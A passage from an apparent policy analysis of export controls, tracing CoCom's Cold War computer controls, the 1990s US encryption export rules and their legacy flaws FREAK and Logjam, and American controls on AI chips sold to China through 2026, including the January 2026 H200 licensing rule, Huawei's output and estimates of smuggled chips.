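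Agreement among supplier countries protects the exporter as well as lengthening the delay. If the United States alone refuses to sell a computer, a Japanese firm may take the order and use the money to improve its next model. If Japan also refuses, the American firm still loses the sale, but its Japanese rival does not gain it. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*, which Congress enacted in the 2018 export control statute, describes multilateral controls as the most effective, and unilateral controls on widely available items as generally less effective.

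CoCom was not based on a treaty, and of its 17 members only the United States controlled re-exports (resale by the first foreign buyer). Smugglers exploited this. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe the diversion of semiconductor equipment in the late 1970s and of a VAX computer in 1983, both of which helped Soviet missile and aerospace designers. In the best-known case, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied computer controls for machine tools, which helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. The paperwork described the Norwegian goods as spare parts for a civilian plant and the Japanese ones as older, uncontrolled models.

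Historians and policy researchers still disagree about how well CoCom worked. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart called the policy on high-performance computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western machine. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but later in the same article they call its results mixed and stress how often Western governments overlooked evasion. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* argued that the security gains far outweighed the lost sales, but that the allies needed to enforce the rules better.

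Part of this disagreement is about which goods to count. A few large supercomputers were much easier to watch than thousands of minicomputers and machine tools. People also judge success differently. A control that lets some goods through can still cause a long delay if the buyer gets too few, gets them late, or has nobody to repair them.

Soviet computing lagged years behind American computing. The most powerful computer that the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, managed 94 million calculations per second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical peak of 160 million. CoCom's controls do not fully explain this lag. Soviet factories struggled to make advanced chips reliably, and government bodies wasted many of the foreign computers they obtained. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist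 agency and the Olympic committee might all bid against each other for the same IBM machine.

CoCom's task was also unusually easy in one respect. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) noted that holding back Soviet weapons development mainly involved one target country and technology from a relatively small group of suppliers. Preventing the spread of chemical weapons involved many countries and much simpler, more widely available technology, so similar controls might achieve little at great cost.

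### When a delay is worth its cost

The gains and losses fit into a simple expression:

**net value = h·d − c − s**

Here *d* is the number of years by which the control delays the rival, and *h* is the security value of each year of delay. *c* is the exporting country's lost sales, and *s* is its lasting loss to competitors that emerge because of the control. The security value and the losses have to be in the same units, which is difficult because nobody has a good way to convert between security and dollars.

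With the invented values *h* = 10, *c* = 12 and *s* = 8, the losses total 20, so the control benefits the exporting country only if the delay *d* exceeds 2 years. A one-year delay leaves the country 10 worse off, and a three-year delay leaves it 10 better off. In general, the break-even delay is (*c* + *s*) / *h*.

Foreign availability badly weakens a control because it reduces *d* without reducing the losses. If the buyer can get an equally good product next week, *d* is close to zero, but the American company still loses the sale to a foreign one. Poor controllability also shortens the delay, though there may be less room for a foreign competitor if the buyer smuggles in American goods.

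Losses can continue after the delay ends. Suppose the rival gets a substitute after two years, but officials take another two to notice and lift the control, and American companies lose a further 3 in sales each year. The break-even delay then rises from 2 years to 2.6. This is why the slow reviews of the 1980s mattered, and why Goodman and colleagues wanted the government to revise its computer thresholds at least every twelve months.

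Estimates of *c* and *s* vary widely. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences study estimated that the American control system cost exporters $9.3 billion a year, and *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites that figure in arguing that the system damaged the country's technology base. Lasting losses are harder to estimate, because a foreign competitor might have emerged even without the controls. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites an earlier finding that unilateral American embargoes on aircraft and jet engines encouraged foreign manufacturers to build relationships with the affected airlines, which could keep buying from them after the embargo ended.

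### Why people disagree about the value of a year

For AI, the largest disagreement may be over *h*. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a critique of American technology controls, Triolo writes that the official case for them rests on a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, the first country to get there will gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps within five to ten years, and could force a change of government in the losing country.

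Triolo regards that advantage as theoretical. He writes that no military has been shown to have gained a decisive new capability from generative AI, and that the US government did no cost-benefit analysis before imposing its sweeping chip controls in October 2022. His complaint about the missing analysis is fair, but armies' current capabilities are weak evidence about the future risk that concerns supporters of the controls.

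Reasonable-sounding estimates of *h* can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year's delay is worth 2 for ordinary military reasons, but 1,000 if it decides who first builds an AI system powerful enough to dominate other countries. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of that will estimate *h* as 2 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 52, while someone who sees a 0.1 per cent chance will estimate it as 3. If the losses are 20, as before, the first person would need a delay of less than five months to justify the control, and the second nearly seven years.

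Beliefs about timing also affect *s*. A foreign chip industry that takes fifteen years to mature hardly matters to someone who expects the decisive moment in five. But it matters a great deal to someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, because market share would then bring in revenue and influence for decades.

Even if powerful AI is expected soon, *h* is large only if the delay comes at the right time and the leading country does something useful with it, such as testing its systems more carefully or strengthening its defences. The delay is worth less if the rival responds by racing harder or taking fewer precautions. People who believe *h* is very high may be tempted to approve any control that might cause some delay, even without good evidence that it will, but they have as much reason as anyone to want an honest estimate of *d*.

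### Encryption, from weapon to ordinary software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a number, can read it. A 40-bit key is one of about 1.1 trillion possible numbers, few enough for a computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find, and no such search could find a 128-bit key.

The US government long treated encryption as a weapon, and the State Department licensed its export. By the 1990s ordinary companies also wanted it, to protect email and credit card numbers. Under a 1992 arrangement, software companies could export mass-market programs fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. The public-key method that two computers used to agree on a key could use numbers of up to 512 bits. Public-key numbers have to be much longer to give the same protection. A National Research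 Council committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

Netscape therefore had two versions of its leading web browser. The boxed version, for sale in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys, but the internet version was limited to 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it. Downloading was much more convenient, so most American users had the weak version too.

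In the summer of 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit system in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer. An intelligence agency could presumably do it much faster.

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could easily get something better. Trusted Information Systems, an American company, had counted 1,181 encryption products from American and foreign makers by March 1996, and thought the foreign ones were about as good as the American ones. But it had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products it had brochures for. When the National Research Council's committee read the documentation for some of the foreign products, it found serious weaknesses, though American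 products were not necessarily more secure. One British program accepted a single character as a key.

In a joint study, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, looked for foreign general-purpose software, such as word processors, with encryption built in. They found none. The difference between built-in encryption and a separate encryption program mattered because most people use whatever comes with the software they already have.

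Congress had asked for the National Research Council report, and its committee of 20 heard from both sides. The committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because they clearly limited sales by American companies, which dominated the market, and foreign companies had not filled the gap. It also accepted that the major powers already had encryption that was unbreakable in practice, and that a motivated person could download a good program. Its estimates of the market affected were too far apart to settle the dispute, ranging from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions.

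Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reported that the committee nevertheless recommended relaxing the controls. The committee thought that demand for encryption would soon surge, and that customers who built their systems on foreign software might never come back. It also considered a harm that *c* and *s* leave out, which was that Americans' own communications were easier to steal under the controls. It concluded that policy should promote the widespread use of cryptography.

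The Clinton administration loosened the controls only partly. On 30 December 1996 it moved responsibility for commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. The administration also exempted encryption from the mandatory reviews of foreign availability, so exporters could not use those reviews to force a change.

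Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that almost nobody outside government was happy with the policy. Ed Appel, a counterintelligence official at the National Security Council, warned that with unbreakable encryption everywhere "it becomes impossible for law enforcement to function". James Bidzos, president of the encryption company RSA Data Security, replied for the industry, "We're going to be exporting jobs, not cryptography".

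### Bernstein and the liberalisation of 2000

The government also had trouble in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. In June 1992 he sent the source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to the State Department with papers explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

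Bernstein's lawyers argued that source code is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it restrains speech in advance. American courts rarely allow that. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with him in a series of rulings, and her 1997 decision is still the leading case on encryption and free speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*. In May 1999 an appeals court upheld her by two votes to one. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, the majority struck down the licensing rules for encryption source code in general, not just as they applied to Bernstein.

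The victory set no lasting precedent because the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records. The government changed the rules before the panel could decide. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore added to the pressure for liberalisation but did not settle how far the government may control the publication of software.

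In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review, so browser makers no longer had to produce a weak version for foreigners. People could also post publicly available source code on the internet if they notified the government. The department kept an embargo on a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, and some requirements for specialised products.

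The weak versions remained in old software. A browser and a website can communicate securely only if both support the same encryption method, so many American websites had accepted export-grade encryption to serve foreign visitors. The network effect that had helped to spread TCP/IP also helped to spread this weak encryption. After 2000 most website operators no longer needed the old setting, but many left it on.

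In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered the browser's opening message so that it asked the website for a 512-bit, export-grade key. A bug made browsers from Apple, Google and other companies accept this key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and then read or change the traffic between the user and the site.

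Logjam, a similar attack, followed two months later. It targeted a different way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie–Hellman, and the weakness was in the security protocol itself, not only in faulty browsers. Many servers relied on the same 512-bit number, so an attacker could do most of the calculation once, in advance, and then break individual connections quickly. Software makers share the blame because they had fifteen years to remove the old code, but they would not have written it without the export rules.

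### Which tests encryption failed

Encryption easily passed the tests of military importance and of buyers able to exploit it. Foreign governments, armies and criminals all had secrets to protect, and they needed no special skill to use a well-made program. The trouble was controllability, where an encryption program was about as far from a supercomputer as a product could be:

| | Supercomputer, 1980s | Multiprocessor workstation, 1995 | Encryption program on the internet, 1996 | American browser or office software, 1996 |
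|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Large, often with special cooling | Fits in a rack or on a desk | A file | A file |
| Entry price | Often tens of millions of dollars | A few hundred thousand dollars or less | Often nothing | Low or nothing |
| Number in use | Few | Thousands | Anyone can copy it | Millions |
| Makers | A few, mainly American and Japanese | Several, mainly American | Many, in many countries | A few, nearly all American |
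| Need for the maker's support | High | Low | Low | Companies want it |

The controls had some effect because, unlike with downloadable encryption programs, a handful of American companies made nearly all browsers and office software, and corporate customers wanted a reputable supplier. The government could not stop anyone from copying a program, but it could influence what Netscape and Microsoft put in theirs. For a few years, this gave it some control over the encryption that most people used by default.

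The stated purpose of the export controls on encryption was delay, so their defenders can argue that the controls gave intelligence agencies years of easier interception. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did. Supporters pointed out that much of the intercepted foreign traffic was still unencrypted, and the committee agreed that the controls had contributed to this. How much they contributed is less clear, because few people used encryption in the United States either, where the law did not limit it.

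The delay also varied with the target. It was close to zero for a major power with its own cryptographers, and perhaps several years for a company or minor official who used standard American software. The second group may still have been very useful to the NSA, since people with important secrets often talk to people who take fewer precautions. But the controls also weakened the protection of careless Americans, and any foreign agency with a fast enough computer could exploit that.

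Whether the bargain was worth it depends on intercepts that remain secret, so outsiders cannot confidently estimate *h* for the 1990s. The officials who could read those intercepts accepted liberalisation in 2000. They may have concluded that controls would add little further delay, but by then they were also under pressure from the software industry, Congress and the courts.

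## Market structure: controls on AI chips

AI chips fit in a suitcase as easily as the microprocessors that American officials gave up trying to control in the 1990s, but they are much harder to make. Only a few companies can carry out each main step in making them, and the best are in the United States or friendly countries. Governments therefore have a chance of keeping these chips from China that they never had with encryption software.

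### Concentration and chokepoints

A market is concentrated when a few suppliers make most of the sales. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, is far above that threshold. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of shipments in the second quarter of 2025 at 62 per cent, Micron's at 21 and Samsung's at 17, which gives a score of 62² + 21² + 17² = 4,574.

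A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that their governments can deny its products to others. The number of governments matters more than the number of companies, since one government can stop every firm on its territory from exporting. The time a newcomer needs to start production also matters, because a concentrated market is not a chokepoint if a buyer that is cut off can build its own factory within a year.

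Concentration also gives buyers a reason to develop substitutes. Suppose a buyer would lose 100 if it could no longer get a component, and estimates a 30 per cent chance that any given supplier's government will cut it off. With one supplier, the expected loss is 30, so a substitute that costs 10 to develop is worth developing. With three suppliers whose governments decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so the expected loss is only 2.7 and the substitute is not worth developing. If the three governments act together, as CoCom's members did, the expected loss is 30 again.

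### The steps in making an AI chip

American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips and have other companies manufacture them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and assumes that it will use about 52 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China also has capable designers, including Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Their main difficulty is getting their chips manufactured.

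TSMC of Taiwan makes processors for nearly all the leading designers, and in mid-2025 it earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue. Nvidia's newest chips use a TSMC process that fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer.

Huawei has got around these controls before. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Manufacturers must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster.

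SMIC lags largely because it lacks the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has never allowed exports of these machines to China. The United States also has leverage over ASML because the company makes its light sources in California. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use older ones and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. News reports in December 2025 described a Chinese EUV prototype that had yet to make a working chip, and Epoch AI expects production machines only after 2030.

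Memory is currently the tightest constraint on Huawei. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips with thousands of fine connections to the processor, and the stacking is difficult. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity.

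| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments that can refuse China | China's alternative in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei, Cambricon and others, with weaker chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States through the foreign direct product rule | SMIC, at about half the density |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands, United States | None in production |
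| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT and the smaller XMC, in limited quantities |

No government controls the whole chip supply chain, so Washington needs the other governments involved to keep cooperating. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American policy has changed too often for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan around it.

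### CUDA, a standard with an owner

Nvidia's lead in design depends partly on software. A program written for CUDA, which the company released in 2007, will not run directly on a chip from AMD or Huawei. A company that wants to change suppliers has to rewrite some of its code, fix new errors, retrain its engineers and tune everything for speed again. Epoch AI notes that changing the software that serves a model can alter its performance more than tenfold on identical hardware.

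Suppose switching costs a company $20 million and a rival supplier's chips do the same work for 20 per cent less. Switching saves money only if the company would otherwise spend more than $100 million on Nvidia chips. If better tools cut the switching cost to $5 million, the threshold falls to $25 million. These figures are invented, but they show why the largest buyers can leave Nvidia first, and why a tool that makes programs portable threatens Nvidia even if the rival chips stay the same.

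The most important of these tools is PyTorch, a free programming framework that Meta developed and handed over to the Linux Foundation in 2022. A developer using PyTorch requests an operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and PyTorch passes the request to whatever software drives the chip. Most AI developers therefore write little or no CUDA code. PyTorch is like the imperfect gateway between TCP/IP and OSI in the earlier example. It gives users of other chips some of the benefit of CUDA's popularity, but not all of it, because programmers often write the fastest specialised routines for Nvidia's chips first.

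AMD's ROCm is open source, and its commands are so similar to CUDA's that a program can translate much of the code automatically. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, also connects to PyTorch. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

Huawei's CANN software is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

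The controls may help Huawei improve CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Nvidia improved CUDA by working with demanding customers who kept finding its weak points. Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips now have to run more of their work on Huawei's, and so find the faults in CANN. Epoch AI thinks this could create a similar feedback loop for CANN, though it has barely started, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

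CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, has a single owner, as IBM's Systems Network Architecture did. A government that can stop Nvidia's shipments can also keep foreign developers from getting new hardware to run their CUDA programs. Nobody could withdraw TCP/IP, the open networking standard, so its users had much less reason to develop an alternative than CUDA's users do. CUDA is therefore more useful than TCP/IP as an instrument of control, and riskier for a foreign company to build on.

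### Controls on sales to China since 2022

In October 2022 BIS required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. This ruled out Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the connections and legally sold the modified chips, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers for about a year. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment in the October 2022 rules.

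BIS removed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Chinese companies had time to prepare for the December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By the time the restrictions took effect, the companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Ascend chips.

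The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026, but it kept narrower controls and added others. BIS now also requires licences for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion to China. It exempts qualifying American companies in those countries.

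In July 2025 the administration lifted the restriction on the H20. China's internet regulator then ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. President Trump nevertheless said later that year that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200.

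### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. The change applies only to chips already on sale in the United States and to buyers in China or Macau.

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The MI325X's TPP is about 20,900, just under the limit. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second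 on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 54,000, far over the limit.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans. Exports of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, measured by total TPP. If Americans had received 2 million H200s, the exporter could send China up to 1 million. The cap counts shipments since the product's launch, so the exporter can still use an old chip's allowance after American buyers have moved on to newer ones.

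The exporter must also describe the physical security of the Chinese data centre and how its operator screens customers. It must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or who belong to companies from there, and confirm that no military or intelligence user will get access. A cloud provider that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users. Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and BIS has limited means of checking what happens inside a data centre in China.

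A laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before export. The laboratory must be headquartered in the country and have no financial interest in the sale. Its tests can show that a box of H200s contains nothing more powerful, but not how the buyer will use them.

The testing requirement also lets the US government charge a tariff on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and direct shipments from there to China still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States first and pay a 25 per cent tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but an import tariff can raise the same money.

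BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A Chinese firm may therefore find it easier to get H200s for use in Shanghai than in Frankfurt, which is hard to explain if the aim is to keep the chips where Americans can monitor them. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year but did not estimate how many chips they would cover. Applicants eventually requested millions of chips.

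### What China bought

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

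China's own import limits are a likely reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales that quarter would pay for about 90,000 chips at an assumed $27,000 each, so those sales can account for only a small part of the stockpile. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out that Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity to run the chips there.

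Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. They wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, which means running a model after training. This division makes sense if the aim is to build up a domestic industry, because inference is easier to move to a weaker chip and generates steady demand.

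Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars China from buying, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Buyers would be unlikely to pay this much if Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality.

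### How good Chinese chips are, and how many there are

Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. It performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, while Nvidia's current B300 performs 13,500 trillion. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for an Ascend 950 and $40,000 for a B300, the B300's lead narrows to about 3.4 times as much processing per dollar. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often matters more than processing power when a model is producing text.

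Epoch AI compares total output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. Its central estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, about 26 times Huawei's total. Even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

To estimate Huawei's output, Epoch AI added up the chips that each of its sources of memory could support:

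| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of Huawei's AI chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the stockpile of that memory should run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028 would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

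Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total processing power comes mainly from memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 it should come almost as much from better chips. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much processing power. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should reduce the memory ratio to 11, but Nvidia's better chips should raise the ratio of processing power per gigabyte to 9, for a total gap of about 100 times. More memory will not close the gap unless Huawei's processors also improve faster than Nvidia's.

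Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It already sells a system that links 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and plans one with 8,192. Distant chips in the larger system share slower connections, so it works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well the larger system works.

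In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, accounted for the faster schedule and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had reached a similar conclusion by comparing the two companies' published plans. It found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projected that they would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

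These forecasts rely on company announcements and on guesses about factory output, which neither government publishes. They also count theoretical processing power, which probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do in practice because its software is weaker. But the gap is so large that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three without changing the conclusion.

Huawei's position inside China looks much stronger. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But Huawei could dominate this market without a product comparable to its main competitor's, because two governments have closed the market to that competitor.

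### Smuggling and China's share of computing power

Smuggled chips make up a large part of China's supply. Epoch AI made two estimates of their number, one of which started from court cases and news investigations covering about 280,000 H100-equivalents of diverted chips. In the largest case, prosecutors alleged that employees of the server maker Supermicro had diverted $2.5 billion worth of hardware. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

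The other method started with dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Journalists had found dozens of them, and some described how much they sold. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by their likely sales, with an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, and got about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, which Epoch AI estimated partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

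The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 9 per cent of the world total, or 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million, but included chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. A companion ChinaTalk analysis estimated that running the services Chinese companies provide takes 237,000 H100-equivalents at full capacity, or 431,000 if chips are busy 55 per cent of the time. Adding about 128,000 for training gives a minimum of around 558,000. Chips in reserve or in transit would raise that figure, so the estimates may be compatible, but they are very uncertain.

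### The gap between models

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in AI chips. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind. Chatham House takes DeepSeek's success as evidence that better algorithms and memory management can make up for restricted hardware.

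DeepSeek is a less clear example. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first round of controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American companies can also copy the methods that DeepSeek publishes and run them on more hardware.

The model gap is so much smaller for several other reasons. Chinese companies can train on smuggled, stockpiled or rented Nvidia chips, and they can learn from published research and the outputs of American models. Training one good model also takes only a small part of a country's computing power, so a national shortage first reduces experiments and the capacity to serve customers, neither of which benchmarks measure.

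Some developers have trained models on Chinese chips. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu said it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. These cases and DeepSeek's failure with R2 suggest that training on Ascend chips is possible but difficult, and easiest for Huawei itself.

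### What American companies lost

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. When the United States restricted exports of its H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, and said it would lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

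The broadest study of such losses covers more than AI. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva examined American export controls against particular Chinese companies and found in 2024 that the affected American suppliers had lost about $130 billion in stock market value. The suppliers also became less profitable and did not find enough new customers elsewhere. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, however, so the fall may overstate or understate the sales that companies eventually lose.

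Since 2025, American export controls have probably cost Nvidia much less than the value of the sales it missed in China. Memory and advanced factory capacity are scarce, so Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips it might have sent to China. The controls also cost Nvidia less because China's import limits would have blocked some of those sales under any American policy. The lasting damage could still be large if Huawei later uses its protected home market to compete abroad.

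### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency?

China's policy of building its own chip industry predates the October 2022 controls, which critics often say prompted it. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed for 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials. Huawei released CANN in 2018. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes self-sufficiency in advanced chipmaking as a top government priority for many years.

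Some of this early work followed earlier American restrictions, which cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. But neither action can explain plans from 2014 and 2015. The later investment funds were larger, at about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The increase fits the view that the restrictions accelerated an existing policy, but also the simpler explanation that AI had become more important and chip factories more expensive.

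The controls affected Chinese companies more than their government. While Alibaba and Tencent could buy Nvidia's chips freely, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software, however much money the state gave Huawei. The controls gave Huawei customers. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2025 that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk obsolescence.

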